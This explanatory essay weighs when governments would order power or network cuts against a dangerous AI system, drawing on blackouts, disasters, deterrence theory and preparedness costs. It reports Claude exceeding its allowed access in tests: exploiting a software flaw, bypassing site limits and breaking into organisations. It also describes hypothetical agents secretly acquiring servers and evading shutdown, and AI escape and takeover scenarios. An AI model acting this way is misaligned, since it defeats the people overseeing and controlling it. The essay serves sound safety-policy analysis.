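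If an AI system had already done visible harm, such as damaging a hospital or a bank, a shutdown would be easier to order, but the system might also have spread. Most of the dangers in these past cases couldn't react to a shutdown. PG&E could warn its customers because the warning wouldn't affect the wind. Of the opponents listed, only the hijackers of 2001 might have responded, and the FAA gave no public notice.

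Well-known shutdowns are a biased sample. If visible harm came before five of seven shutdowns, that doesn't mean it usually leads to one, because there could be 50 other cases of similar visible harm in which nobody acted. Warnings that officials ignored or rejected rarely leave a record unless a disaster follows. The sample also misses small, successful precautions. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) cites a survey in which infrastructure operators reported 149 protective actions prompted by the May 2024 storm, very few of which made the news. Expensive shutdowns may therefore be rarer than the famous cases suggest, and shutdowns that cost almost nothing may be more common.

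## Why do officials delay costly emergency orders?

Officials warned about a dangerous AI system may have good reason to wait before cutting power or networks. The warning could be wrong, and a needless blackout would kill people and cost billions of dollars. But officials also delay emergency orders because they fear lawsuits, expect criticism for false alarms, or don't understand what is happening until it is too late.

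### When does a warning justify a cut?

A cut is worth its cost if p × e × L is greater than C, where:

- p is the chance that the warning is true
- e is the share of the harm that the cut would prevent
- L is the loss if the warning is true and nobody acts
- C is the cost of the cut, including deaths

Suppose a power cut costs $100 billion, roughly the estimate for one day without power across the United States. If the warning is true, the AI system will do $10 trillion of damage, about a third of what the country produces in a year. The cut would prevent half of that damage, or $5 trillion. Since $100 billion is 2% of $5 trillion, officials should order the cut if they think the warning has more than a 2% chance of being true.

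With the same L and e, a cheaper cut needs much weaker evidence:

| Cut | Estimated cost | Lowest chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Five large AI campuses idle for a day | $70 million | 0.0014% |
| Texas without power for a day | $10 billion to $30 billion | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| The United States without power for a day | $95 billion | 1.9% |
| The United States without power for two weeks | $750 billion | 15% |

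A narrow cut would usually prevent less of the harm than a broad one. But even if closing the five campuses prevented only 1% of the harm, a 0.07% chance of the harm occurring would be enough to justify closing them. The table also leaves out deaths. A one-day national blackout would cause an estimated 1,200 to 3,800 deaths, which would add $12 billion to $38 billion to its cost at $10 million per death.

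The rule's result depends on guesses. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate the probability p, so one expert might say 0.5% and another 10%. The loss L can cause even more trouble, because if officials treat human extinction as an infinite loss, the rule requires a national blackout after every warning, however weak.

### When is it worth waiting for more information?

Waiting has value if officials might learn something that changes their decision. Suppose the warning behind the $100 billion cut has a 5% chance of being true, and investigators could find out for certain by tomorrow. Waiting then has a 95% chance of saving the whole $100 billion, so it is worth $95 billion on average.

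But if the warning is true, waiting gives the AI system another day to spread, so the cut would prevent less of the harm. Each percentage point that e falls would then cost $100 billion, or $5 billion on average when false warnings are included. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if e falls by less than 19 points, from 50% to above 31%.

Officials have less reason to wait when the warning is stronger. If the chance is 30%, waiting saves only $70 billion on average and each percentage point lost from e costs $30 billion, so officials should wait only if e will fall by less than about two points. Fast growth also weakens the case for waiting. If an AI system doubled its number of copies every six hours, investigators would have sixteen times as many to find after a day, and a cut might no longer achieve much.

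Officials can also wait too long through a series of delays that each seem sensible. Suppose the share of harm a cut would prevent, e, starts at 50% and falls by ten points a day, while investigators keep expecting an answer the next morning. If the chance of harm is 5%, waiting one more day looks right every time. After three days, however, the cut would prevent only 20% of the harm and would barely be worth its cost. After four days, it would not be worth ordering without stronger evidence.

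### Ohio in 2003 and Texas in 2021

Grid operators sometimes have to decide within minutes whether to cut power to some customers to protect the grid. Ohio operators didn't disconnect anyone in 2003, and the blackout spread across the Northeast. In 2021, operators in Texas disconnected customers just in time to save the grid.

The trouble in Ohio began at FirstEnergy, the company that supplied Cleveland and Akron. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, FirstEnergy's alarm software failed shortly after 14:14, and nobody in the control room realised for over an hour. Three major power lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41 after touching trees. A fourth failed just before 16:06 and set off the wider collapse.

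The load shedding needed to prevent the 2003 blackout grew as the operators waited. According to the task force's models, disconnecting 500 to 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the fourth line running. Just before that line failed, the operators would have had to disconnect 1,500 MW. Minutes later, load shedding could no longer stop the collapse, which cut off 61,800 MW.

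FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load, and the responsibility under industry policy, but for most of the afternoon they didn't know they needed to. Neighbouring companies and power stations kept phoning to report trouble, but the operators trusted their alarms, which were silent, and assumed the fault was on somebody else's network. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times, the last at 15:46, to say that his plant was close to shutting down.

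Ignorance explains only part of the delay. At about 15:45, FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. That left 20 minutes to act, but the company never declared an emergency. Its operators had not trained for one on a simulator, and its procedures for disconnecting customers were mainly for electricity shortages, which leave time to send staff out to work the switches.

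People outside FirstEnergy also lost time checking an unusual request. At 15:35, a neighbouring company asked for the power crossing an overloaded line to be cut by 350 MW. Most such requests are for 25 to 50 MW, so staff tried to confirm why this one was so large. The line failed six minutes later. The task force found that the reduction would have made little difference. Even so, an official asked to black out a city because of an AI system would probably want to check the request too.

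The Texas operators had a written rule and instruments that worked. American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, and the frequency falls when customers use more power than the power stations supply. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also tracks how much spare capacity can respond to a sudden loss. NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report* describes what happened as power stations failed in the early hours of 15 February:

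| Time | Frequency | New load shedding ordered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 am | 59.94 Hz | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 am | 59.82 Hz | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 am | 59.50 Hz | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 am | 59.31 Hz | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 am | Rising | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW |

Low reserves triggered the first order, while the frequency was still almost normal. Under ERCOT's rules, the highest emergency level begins when reserves fall below 1,430 MW. That happened at 1:18, and two minutes later the operators told power companies to start disconnecting customers.

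The first orders were too small, and at 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. This started a nine-minute timer on equipment that protects power stations from damage. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected automatically, potentially blacking out the entire grid. The larger orders raised the frequency back above 59.4 Hz after four minutes and 23 seconds.

A written threshold probably helped the Texas operators act quickly, but they also had an easier decision than officials would face over AI. They could see the frequency falling, and they knew that a total blackout would be much worse than a partial one. In the rule's terms, p was close to 100% by 1:50. A threshold would have done little for FirstEnergy's operators, who didn't know their lines had failed. Officials have no single measurement that would warn them about an AI system as the falling frequency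 warned the Texas operators.

The task force also recommended that lawmakers protect operators from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines, because some might otherwise hesitate. It gave no evidence that fear of lawsuits affected anyone in Ohio.

### Hurricane Katrina and the space shuttle Challenger

Fear of liability affected the evacuation of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. The city had adequate warning 56 hours before the storm arrived, according to a congressional committee's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, but Mayor Ray Nagin didn't order a mandatory evacuation until 19 hours before. More than 70,000 people were still in the city when the storm hit.

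Nagin called for a voluntary evacuation on the Saturday afternoon, less than two days before the storm. That evening he said his lawyers were checking whether he could make it mandatory. *Liability fears delayed evacuation order* (2005), a post on the blog Overlawyered, quotes a New Orleans newspaper report that he hesitated because the city might be liable for closing hotels and other businesses. The blog criticises lawsuits, so its writers had a reason to highlight the quotation. But the city's emergency plan already gave the mayor the power to order an evacuation, which makes a delay for legal advice hard to justify.

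Other officials also avoided the word "mandatory". The committee found that parishes (Louisiana's counties) announced "precautionary", "recommended" and "highly suggested" evacuations. A mandatory order would not have emptied New Orleans, since many residents had no car and officials said they wouldn't force anyone to leave. The committee concluded that an earlier order could still have saved lives by making it clear that the government couldn't protect people who stayed.

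The burden of proof was the main obstacle to postponing the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching in unusually cold weather because the boosters' rubber seals might not work. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

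A short delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of a shuttle and seven lives, so even a small chance of failure justified one. But the managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its own AI agents sets the opposite default by requiring staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they can show that the alarm is false. That default is practical because pausing one agent disrupts little, but few officials would accept it for a national power cut.

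Challenger and Katrina are famous because they ended in disaster. In November 2022, NASA left its Artemis I moon rocket on the launch pad as a hurricane approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. By the time the forecast was clearly bad, it was too late to move the rocket, but it suffered only minor damage and launched six days after landfall. Delays that turn out well get much less attention, so no one can tell from the famous cases how often waiting is a mistake.

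### Do voters reward prevention?

Elected officials may delay because voters give them little credit for disasters that don't happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 US counties from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national changes between elections. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness.

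Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparation prevented about $15 of future damage, including more than $7 within a single election cycle. They suggest several reasons why voters still ignored this spending. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparation mostly pays for things whole communities share, such as flood defences. The benefits may also arrive after the president has left office. And voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without preparation.

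The last reason applies even more strongly to an AI shutdown, because nobody could be sure that it had prevented anything. However, Healy and Malhotra studied spending rather than emergency orders, and voters are much more likely to notice a blackout than a new flood wall.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), which found that voters want more money for both preparation and relief, while legislators are more willing to spend on relief. People can, however, support preparation without changing their vote over it. If legislators underestimate that support, officials may also overestimate how much voters would punish a justified precaution. But it is much easier for voters to support a budget for flood defences than to accept a blackout.

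### The problem of false alarms

Officials are likely to demand much stronger evidence than the rule requires, because the rule can justify more false alarms than a government would be likely to survive. If they ordered the $100 billion cut whenever the chance of a real threat was 2%, the average benefit would match the cost, but about 49 out of 50 blackouts would be needless. Even if they waited for a 20% chance, four in five of their orders would be mistakes.

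After people criticised Alabama's officials for evacuations that turned out to be unnecessary, the officials encouraged counties to define smaller evacuation zones and practised reversing traffic lanes more quickly. When Katrina approached, the first evacuation plan was more limited than Governor Bob Riley wanted, and he persuaded other officials to expand it. The committee judged that Alabama's evacuation went relatively well. One state is weak evidence, but it suggests that officials can respond to false alarms by narrowing their orders instead of giving up on them. For AI, that would mean cutting off a few data centres before considering a whole region.

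### A simulated security council responds to rogue AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which RAND tested how people might respond to an attack by AI agents. Participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

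In the exercise's first stage, participants learned that a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second stage, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. After each stage, participants had to recommend what the president should do.

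Uncertainty about the attacker was a major obstacle in the first stage, because the best responses conflicted:

- If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China.
- If an AI system was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

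The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so participants wanted to identify the attacker before choosing between the two. But they also listed measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Officials don't have to identify the attacker before ordering a narrow cut like this.

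Participants said that a different uncertainty, not knowing whether more attacks were coming, would make them favour more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. In every exercise they wanted to shut down systems that the attack might have infected, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or which infrastructure to unplug first, and they asked for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the public. They therefore lacked estimates of e and C as well as p.

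The exercises can't show whether real officials would order a shutdown. Participants faced no lawsuits or elections, and they advised a president rather than giving the order themselves. The attack had also killed people before the first discussion began, which makes it easier to act than a warning alone would. The exercises are more useful for showing what information officials would ask for. The time it takes to get that information could determine how long they wait.

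### Would officials put off an AI shutdown?

Steve Newman, a software engineer, thinks the people in charge of a dangerous AI system would delay shutting it down until it was almost too late. His Second Thoughts essay, *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, was prompted by the OpenAI board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and his reinstatement within days.

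Newman argues that a shutdown would harm people the decision-maker knows, such as employees, investors and customers, while the benefit, a reduction in risk, would be spread over everyone on Earth. The decision-maker would probably work for the company that built the system. The reasons to keep it running would be familiar, but the reason to stop it would be new, confusing and easy to dismiss. Someone could always justify waiting for one more analysis, until whoever was on duty had to decide in a rush.

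In one fictional example, a company's AI agents secretly acquire extra servers. Engineers recommend a shutdown, but thousands of businesses depend on the agents, so the board asks for clearer evidence and allows 24 hours to investigate. Before the day is over, the agents notice that some of their servers are missing and move elsewhere. The board's mistake is to consider the value of what it could learn by waiting, but not how much harder the shutdown would become. The example shows how a reasonable delay could fail, though not how likely that is.

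The OpenAI case supports Newman's argument less strongly. Employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, since his departure threatened a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion. But the board wasn't responding to a dangerous AI system. Newman quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who concluded that the dispute was about control of the company, not safety.

A reader replied under the essay that Newman had the lesson backwards. The board did dismiss Altman, and some people supported the board while they assumed he had done something bad, but turned against it when it gave no convincing explanation. On this view, people would switch off a dangerous AI system if they had "an actual reason to do it".

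The Texas load shedding and the order to land every aircraft on 11 September 2001 support the view that officials act quickly when the danger is obvious, since people acted within minutes in both cases. New Orleans supports Newman's view. The director of the National Hurricane Center spoke to Mayor Nagin personally on the Saturday evening before Hurricane Katrina hit, and Louisiana's governor said on television that the storm could bring 15 to 20 feet of water into the city. Nagin had a very clear reason to order everyone out, but he waited until Sunday.

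A clear reason to shut a system down could come too late, because a system that had done visible harm might already have spread. Newman suggests setting unambiguous criteria for a shutdown in advance, but he expects this to be difficult. By the night of the Texas emergency, ERCOT had been working with a preset minimum level of reserves for 33 years, since 1988.

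## Is the threat to pull the plug credible, and what would make it more so?

A government can credibly threaten to switch off one AI campus because it would lose little by doing so. A threat to black out a whole country is much less credible, since the government's own citizens would suffer most of the damage. Growing dependence on AI would make both threats less credible, though preparation could offset some of this effect.

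### Why a threat that hurts its maker is hard to believe

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that someone who makes a threat says they will do something they would prefer not to do when the time comes. A parent who threatens to cancel the family holiday unless the children stop fighting would lose the holiday too, so the children may keep fighting.

Suppose a government warns AI companies that it will black out the country if a model does $10 billion of damage. The companies can assume it won't, because the blackout would cost about $95 billion a day. But they have good reason to believe a threat to close the campus that runs the model, which would cost perhaps $17 million a day in idle equipment.

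A threat to cut power is in one respect more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because cutting the power might still stop an AI system from doing more damage, while firing back after an enemy has launched its missiles doesn't undo the damage. Officials could therefore order a cut for its direct benefit even if nobody had believed the threat.

Schelling described how committing in advance can make such threats more convincing, because it makes backing down difficult. During the Cold War the United States kept a few thousand soldiers in West Berlin. They were too few to stop a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have made it hard for the United States to stay out of the war. A law requiring a grid operator to disconnect a data centre under stated conditions would also make it harder to back down.

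Another way to make the threat credible is to divide it into small steps. Carrying out the first few shows that more may follow, and each step costs far less than the whole. A government could disconnect one building, then a campus, then a cloud region. This should work well against a company that is ignoring safety rules, but it works badly against an AI system that can copy itself, because each step warns the system and gives it more time.

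Gruetzemacher thinks credible containment measures could deter an AI system from trying to take control, because they would make its plans less certain to succeed. But he notes that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks. A credible switch could even give a hostile system a reason to disable the switch or hide copies of itself first. Deterring companies and governments seems more reliable, since people have much more experience of how they respond to threats.

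Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the idea to rival states in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state's threat to damage a rival's data centres is easier to believe than a threat to black out its own cities, although the rival might retaliate.

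### How dependence changes the calculation

A cut is worth its cost if p × e × L is greater than C, so the lowest chance of real danger that justifies one is C divided by e × L. With a loss (L) of $10 trillion, that chance depends on the cost of the cut and the share of the harm it prevents as follows:

| Cost of the cut (C) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Lowest chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
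| $100 billion | 50% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 50% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 5% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 200% |

In the last case, no warning could justify a shutdown, because even if officials were certain of the danger, they would be spending $1 trillion to prevent $500 billion of damage.

Dependence on AI could raise C in this way, but probably not through output lost during the blackout itself. A one-day national blackout already costs slightly more than the roughly $85 billion of output the United States produces in a day. The country would have to lose about twelve days' output for C to reach $1 trillion. That might happen if AI systems took a long time to restart and firms no longer had staff who could do the work without them.

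Narrow cuts could become more expensive much sooner. The estimate of $70 million a day for closing five large campuses covers only the cost of idle equipment. If AI did a tenth of all the work in the United States and officials switched all that AI off, the country would lose about $8.5 billion of output a day.

Greater dependence could also increase L, because an AI system with access to more services could do more damage. If C and L both rose tenfold, the threshold would stay at 2%. A fall in e is harder to offset and would make every kind of cut less useful.

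*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this dependence might develop. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Markets and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and this need shrinks as AI takes over the work. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace.

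The paper is about humans losing influence rather than power cuts, but its account implies that C would rise as fewer people could do essential work by hand. It also implies that e would fall, because there might be no rogue system to remove. The harm would instead come from thousands of AI systems doing what their owners had asked, and the owners would switch them back on when the power returned.

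The people who would have to order a cut might also become less willing or able to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice, even about what the law is. They also compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less need to please its citizens. A government that relied on AI taxes would lose that income in a shutdown. Gruetzemacher counts it as a form of accidental loss of control when people depend on AI so heavily that they can't agree to shut it off.

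Governments could try to prevent this by requiring people to stay involved in critical work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such limits would mean losing some of AI's benefits, and that the greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

This account is an argument about incentives, and nobody knows how quickly the process would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A few expensive AI failures could interrupt it and persuade firms to keep more staff and manual procedures. Stix and colleagues are less hopeful and think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. An ordinary malfunction could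 be enough, even if developers had learned how to give AI the right goals.

### What if the danger is extinction?

The threshold becomes tiny if L includes human extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 342 million Americans would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion. If a one-day national blackout cost $95 billion and would halve that loss, a chance of extinction of about 0.006%, or 1 in 18,000, would justify it. Even if the blackout cost $1 trillion and averted only 5% of the loss, the threshold would be about 0.6%. Counting people in other countries and future generations would lower these figures further.

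A $95 billion blackout costs about $280 per American and, in this example, reduces each person's chance of dying by 1 in 36,000. People often pay similar amounts for similar reductions in risk, such as when they buy a safer car.

Officials still have good reasons not to follow the rule. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 18,000 chance of extinction from a 1 in a million chance, so almost any alarming report could seem to justify a blackout. The assumed value of e may also be far too high, because a one-day blackout helps if the danger comes from a particular system that people can find and remove, but only gains about a day if the danger is that somebody will eventually build such a system.

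Democratic consent is another obstacle. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base catastrophe policy on the interests of the many people who might live in the far future, because that would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. But they find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This is a better argument for preparing than for ordering a blackout after a faint warning, because voters can debate a budget and change it later.

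### Would a government ever order a broad cut?

There are strong reasons to think no government would carry out a threat to pull the plug. A broad cut to power or networks would kill people, American officials have no quick legal way to order one, and no past precautionary shutdown has blacked out a whole country.

The 2020 lockdowns suggest that societies will accept very large losses. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That loss was about $850 billion, more than the estimated $750 billion for a two-week national blackout.

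However, the lockdowns didn't cause all of that loss, since many people would have stayed at home anyway. The loss was also spread over months, and electricity, hospitals and food shops kept working. The lockdowns therefore show that the financial cost alone might not prevent a broad cut, at least if an AI system were already killing people. They are much weaker evidence of whether a government would act on a warning.

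The pandemic also suggests that people accept smaller losses than the usual value of a life would justify. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 0.3% chance of death is worth $30,000, but the United States gave up only about $2,600 per person. Part of the difference is reasonable, because the measures couldn't prevent every death. But officials who calculated a 2% threshold for a blackout might still wait for a much stronger warning.

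A third view is that only narrow cuts need to be credible, because officials who act early will never need a broad one. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when an AI system has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify. Closing one campus then might end the incident.

In June 2026 US authorities ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new model Claude Fable 5. The order also affected another model, Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all its customers, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models itself and nobody cut the power, so the case shows only that a government can stop a model when the company cooperates.

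The view that narrow cuts are enough is convincing for a training run on a known campus, but less so for a system that can spread. If everyone knows that officials will never go beyond one campus, a system with copies in a second region is safe from them. Narrow cuts would be more useful if officials could credibly threaten to go at least one step further, for example by closing a cloud region for a few hours.

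### The cut Anthropic made in October 2026

Anthropic recently made a network cut that involved little sacrifice. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on the internet that it should not have done. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company reported minimal harm but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

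Anthropic had taken smaller steps before the suspension. In late July it reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The first happened in April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September the company had built a tool that automatically stops escape attempts and had cut off most outbound internet traffic. The suspension became public about ten weeks after the July report.

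Anthropic's suspension proves very little about whether anyone would cut off an AI system when doing so is expensive. It applied only to tests, so customers could keep using Claude. Anthropic controlled both the model and the connection, needed nobody's permission and could reverse the decision at any time. It was also responding to things that had already happened.

Other measures by AI companies have been similarly limited. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing some training and slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. Companies will evidently make a cut when they have little to lose, though even then they may take months.

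### Making a cut easier to survive

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a cut if they know society can withstand it. He would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He says no government has acted on their findings. He also wants countries to protect their supplies of medicine and electricity.

Such preparations would mainly reduce C, but they could also increase e. A country that could manage for a week without power would have longer to search for copies of an AI system before reconnecting.

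Gruetzemacher doesn't estimate what these preparations would cost, but the prices of a few measures are known:

- **Mobile masts:** An hour of backup at every feasible British site would cost up to £1.8 billion, or about 0.06% of a year's British output.
- **Home ventilators:** At $700 each, the price quoted to one New Zealand patient, 100,000 backup batteries would cost $70 million, which would be worth paying if they saved seven lives.
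- **Hospital fuel:** Enough diesel to run a 100-kilowatt generator for 72 hours would cost only a few thousand dollars, though a hospital might also need a bigger tank.

Batteries for patients look like an especially good investment because a small sum protects people who could die within minutes. General backup power would do less to change the decision. In the northern Illinois model, doubling the number of customers with backup reduces the cost of a one-day blackout by about 18%. If that held nationally, the threshold for a one-day blackout would fall only from 1.9% to about 1.6%.

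The United States could afford far more than this. Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk from AI, how soon it might arrive and how well spending would reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of output, and that Jones recommends at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year. But in about a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked. Jones studied spending to reduce AI risk in general, so his result supports spending on backup only if a cut would stop a dangerous system.

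Longer backup power at data centres would keep AI systems running after a power cut. Regulators could instead require long backup for hospitals and phone masts, and a way to switch off the generators at AI sites. Gruetzemacher proposes that people keep physical controls, which no cyberattack can bypass, for shutting down large energy systems, and that restarting those systems should need two authorised people. The same design would suit a data centre's generators.

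### Separate sites for AI

Officials could cut off AI with less disruption to banks and hospitals if AI chips were in different buildings from the servers those institutions use. Moving existing chips would be expensive, since new buildings, land and utilities cost about $12 billion per gigawatt, based on Epoch AI's figures. Requiring separate buildings only at new sites would cost much less, because companies already build large campuses mainly for AI.

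Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing AI sites far from population centres, as part of their plan for deterrence between states. Distance would protect residents if a rival attacked a site. For a power cut, a separate electricity connection matters more than distance, because a remote site could still share a substation with a local hospital.

Separation helps much less once AI itself is the essential service. A hospital that relies on a model to decide which patients need urgent care would need a different model running elsewhere or enough trained staff to make those decisions without one.

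### Preset triggers and rehearsals

A preset trigger is one way to make the advance commitment that Schelling described. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit-breakers for AI accidents could begin now with little political difficulty, because stock exchanges, nuclear plants and electricity grids already use them. Plans for fighting a hostile AI system would be politically harder, since they need approval at the level of national security.

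The trigger needs to be something people or machines can measure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A data centre could use a similar trigger to disconnect its outside network when a model under test sends data to an unapproved address.

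Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit-breaker disconnect the system if anyone tampers with the breaker. This makes sense for a single campus, where a one-hour false alarm might waste about $700,000 of equipment time. But it would be dangerous for a national grid, because anyone who sabotaged the breaker could black out the country.

Rehearsals would show whether a switch works and reveal any doubts about who may use it, as New Zealand's solar storm exercise did. A yearly exercise could disconnect a real AI campus for an hour, which would cost about as much as a false alarm. It would also help convince companies that the government was willing to use the switch. The government could announce that the exercise had taken place without publishing the details, which a hostile AI system might use.

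### Political misuse, false alarms and neglect

A shutdown that did less collateral damage would be easier to abuse. Governments already shut down the internet to control protests and information, and a government that could turn off a single company's AI might use that power to punish a critic. The US order of June 2026 came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. The authorities cited national security and may have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell a safety order from a political one.

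The damage a broad cut would do gives some protection against abuse, because few leaders would black out a city to hurt one company. A narrow switch lacks that protection, so it needs legal limits. Getting a court's approval first could take too long in an emergency. A better rule might let officials act at once but end the cut after 72 hours unless a court renewed it. It would also require officials to publish their reasons and compensate the company if they were wrong.

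False alarms are affordable if the cut is narrow. Closing five large campuses for one day every month would waste about $840 million of equipment time a year, less than 1% of the cost of a single one-day national blackout. The damage to trust could matter more than the money. Stix and colleagues warn that experts don't agree on what counts as a loss of control, so people might "cry wolf" over lesser events and make the public doubt the real danger. Staff who had been through a dozen needless closures might also find ways to avoid the next one. Agreeing on definitions in advance would help, as would a public record of which alarms turned out to be real.

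Preparations could also go unused for decades. Batteries wear out, trained staff retire, and voters have given presidents little credit for spending on preparedness. The Texas grid operator maintained its reserve threshold for decades, but its staff monitored reserves as part of their daily work.

Jackson gives politicians a reason to maintain preparations even if they doubt the extreme dangers. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, and argues that a country that limits the damage could eventually gain more from AI than one that adopted it first. He supports this with hypothetical scenarios, so it remains a prediction. But phone batteries, offline card payments and practice in working without computers would also be useful in storms and cyberattacks, which happen often enough to keep people interested in maintaining them. A switch meant only for a rogue AI system could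 easily fail when needed, unless the law required regular tests, because it would have no everyday use.
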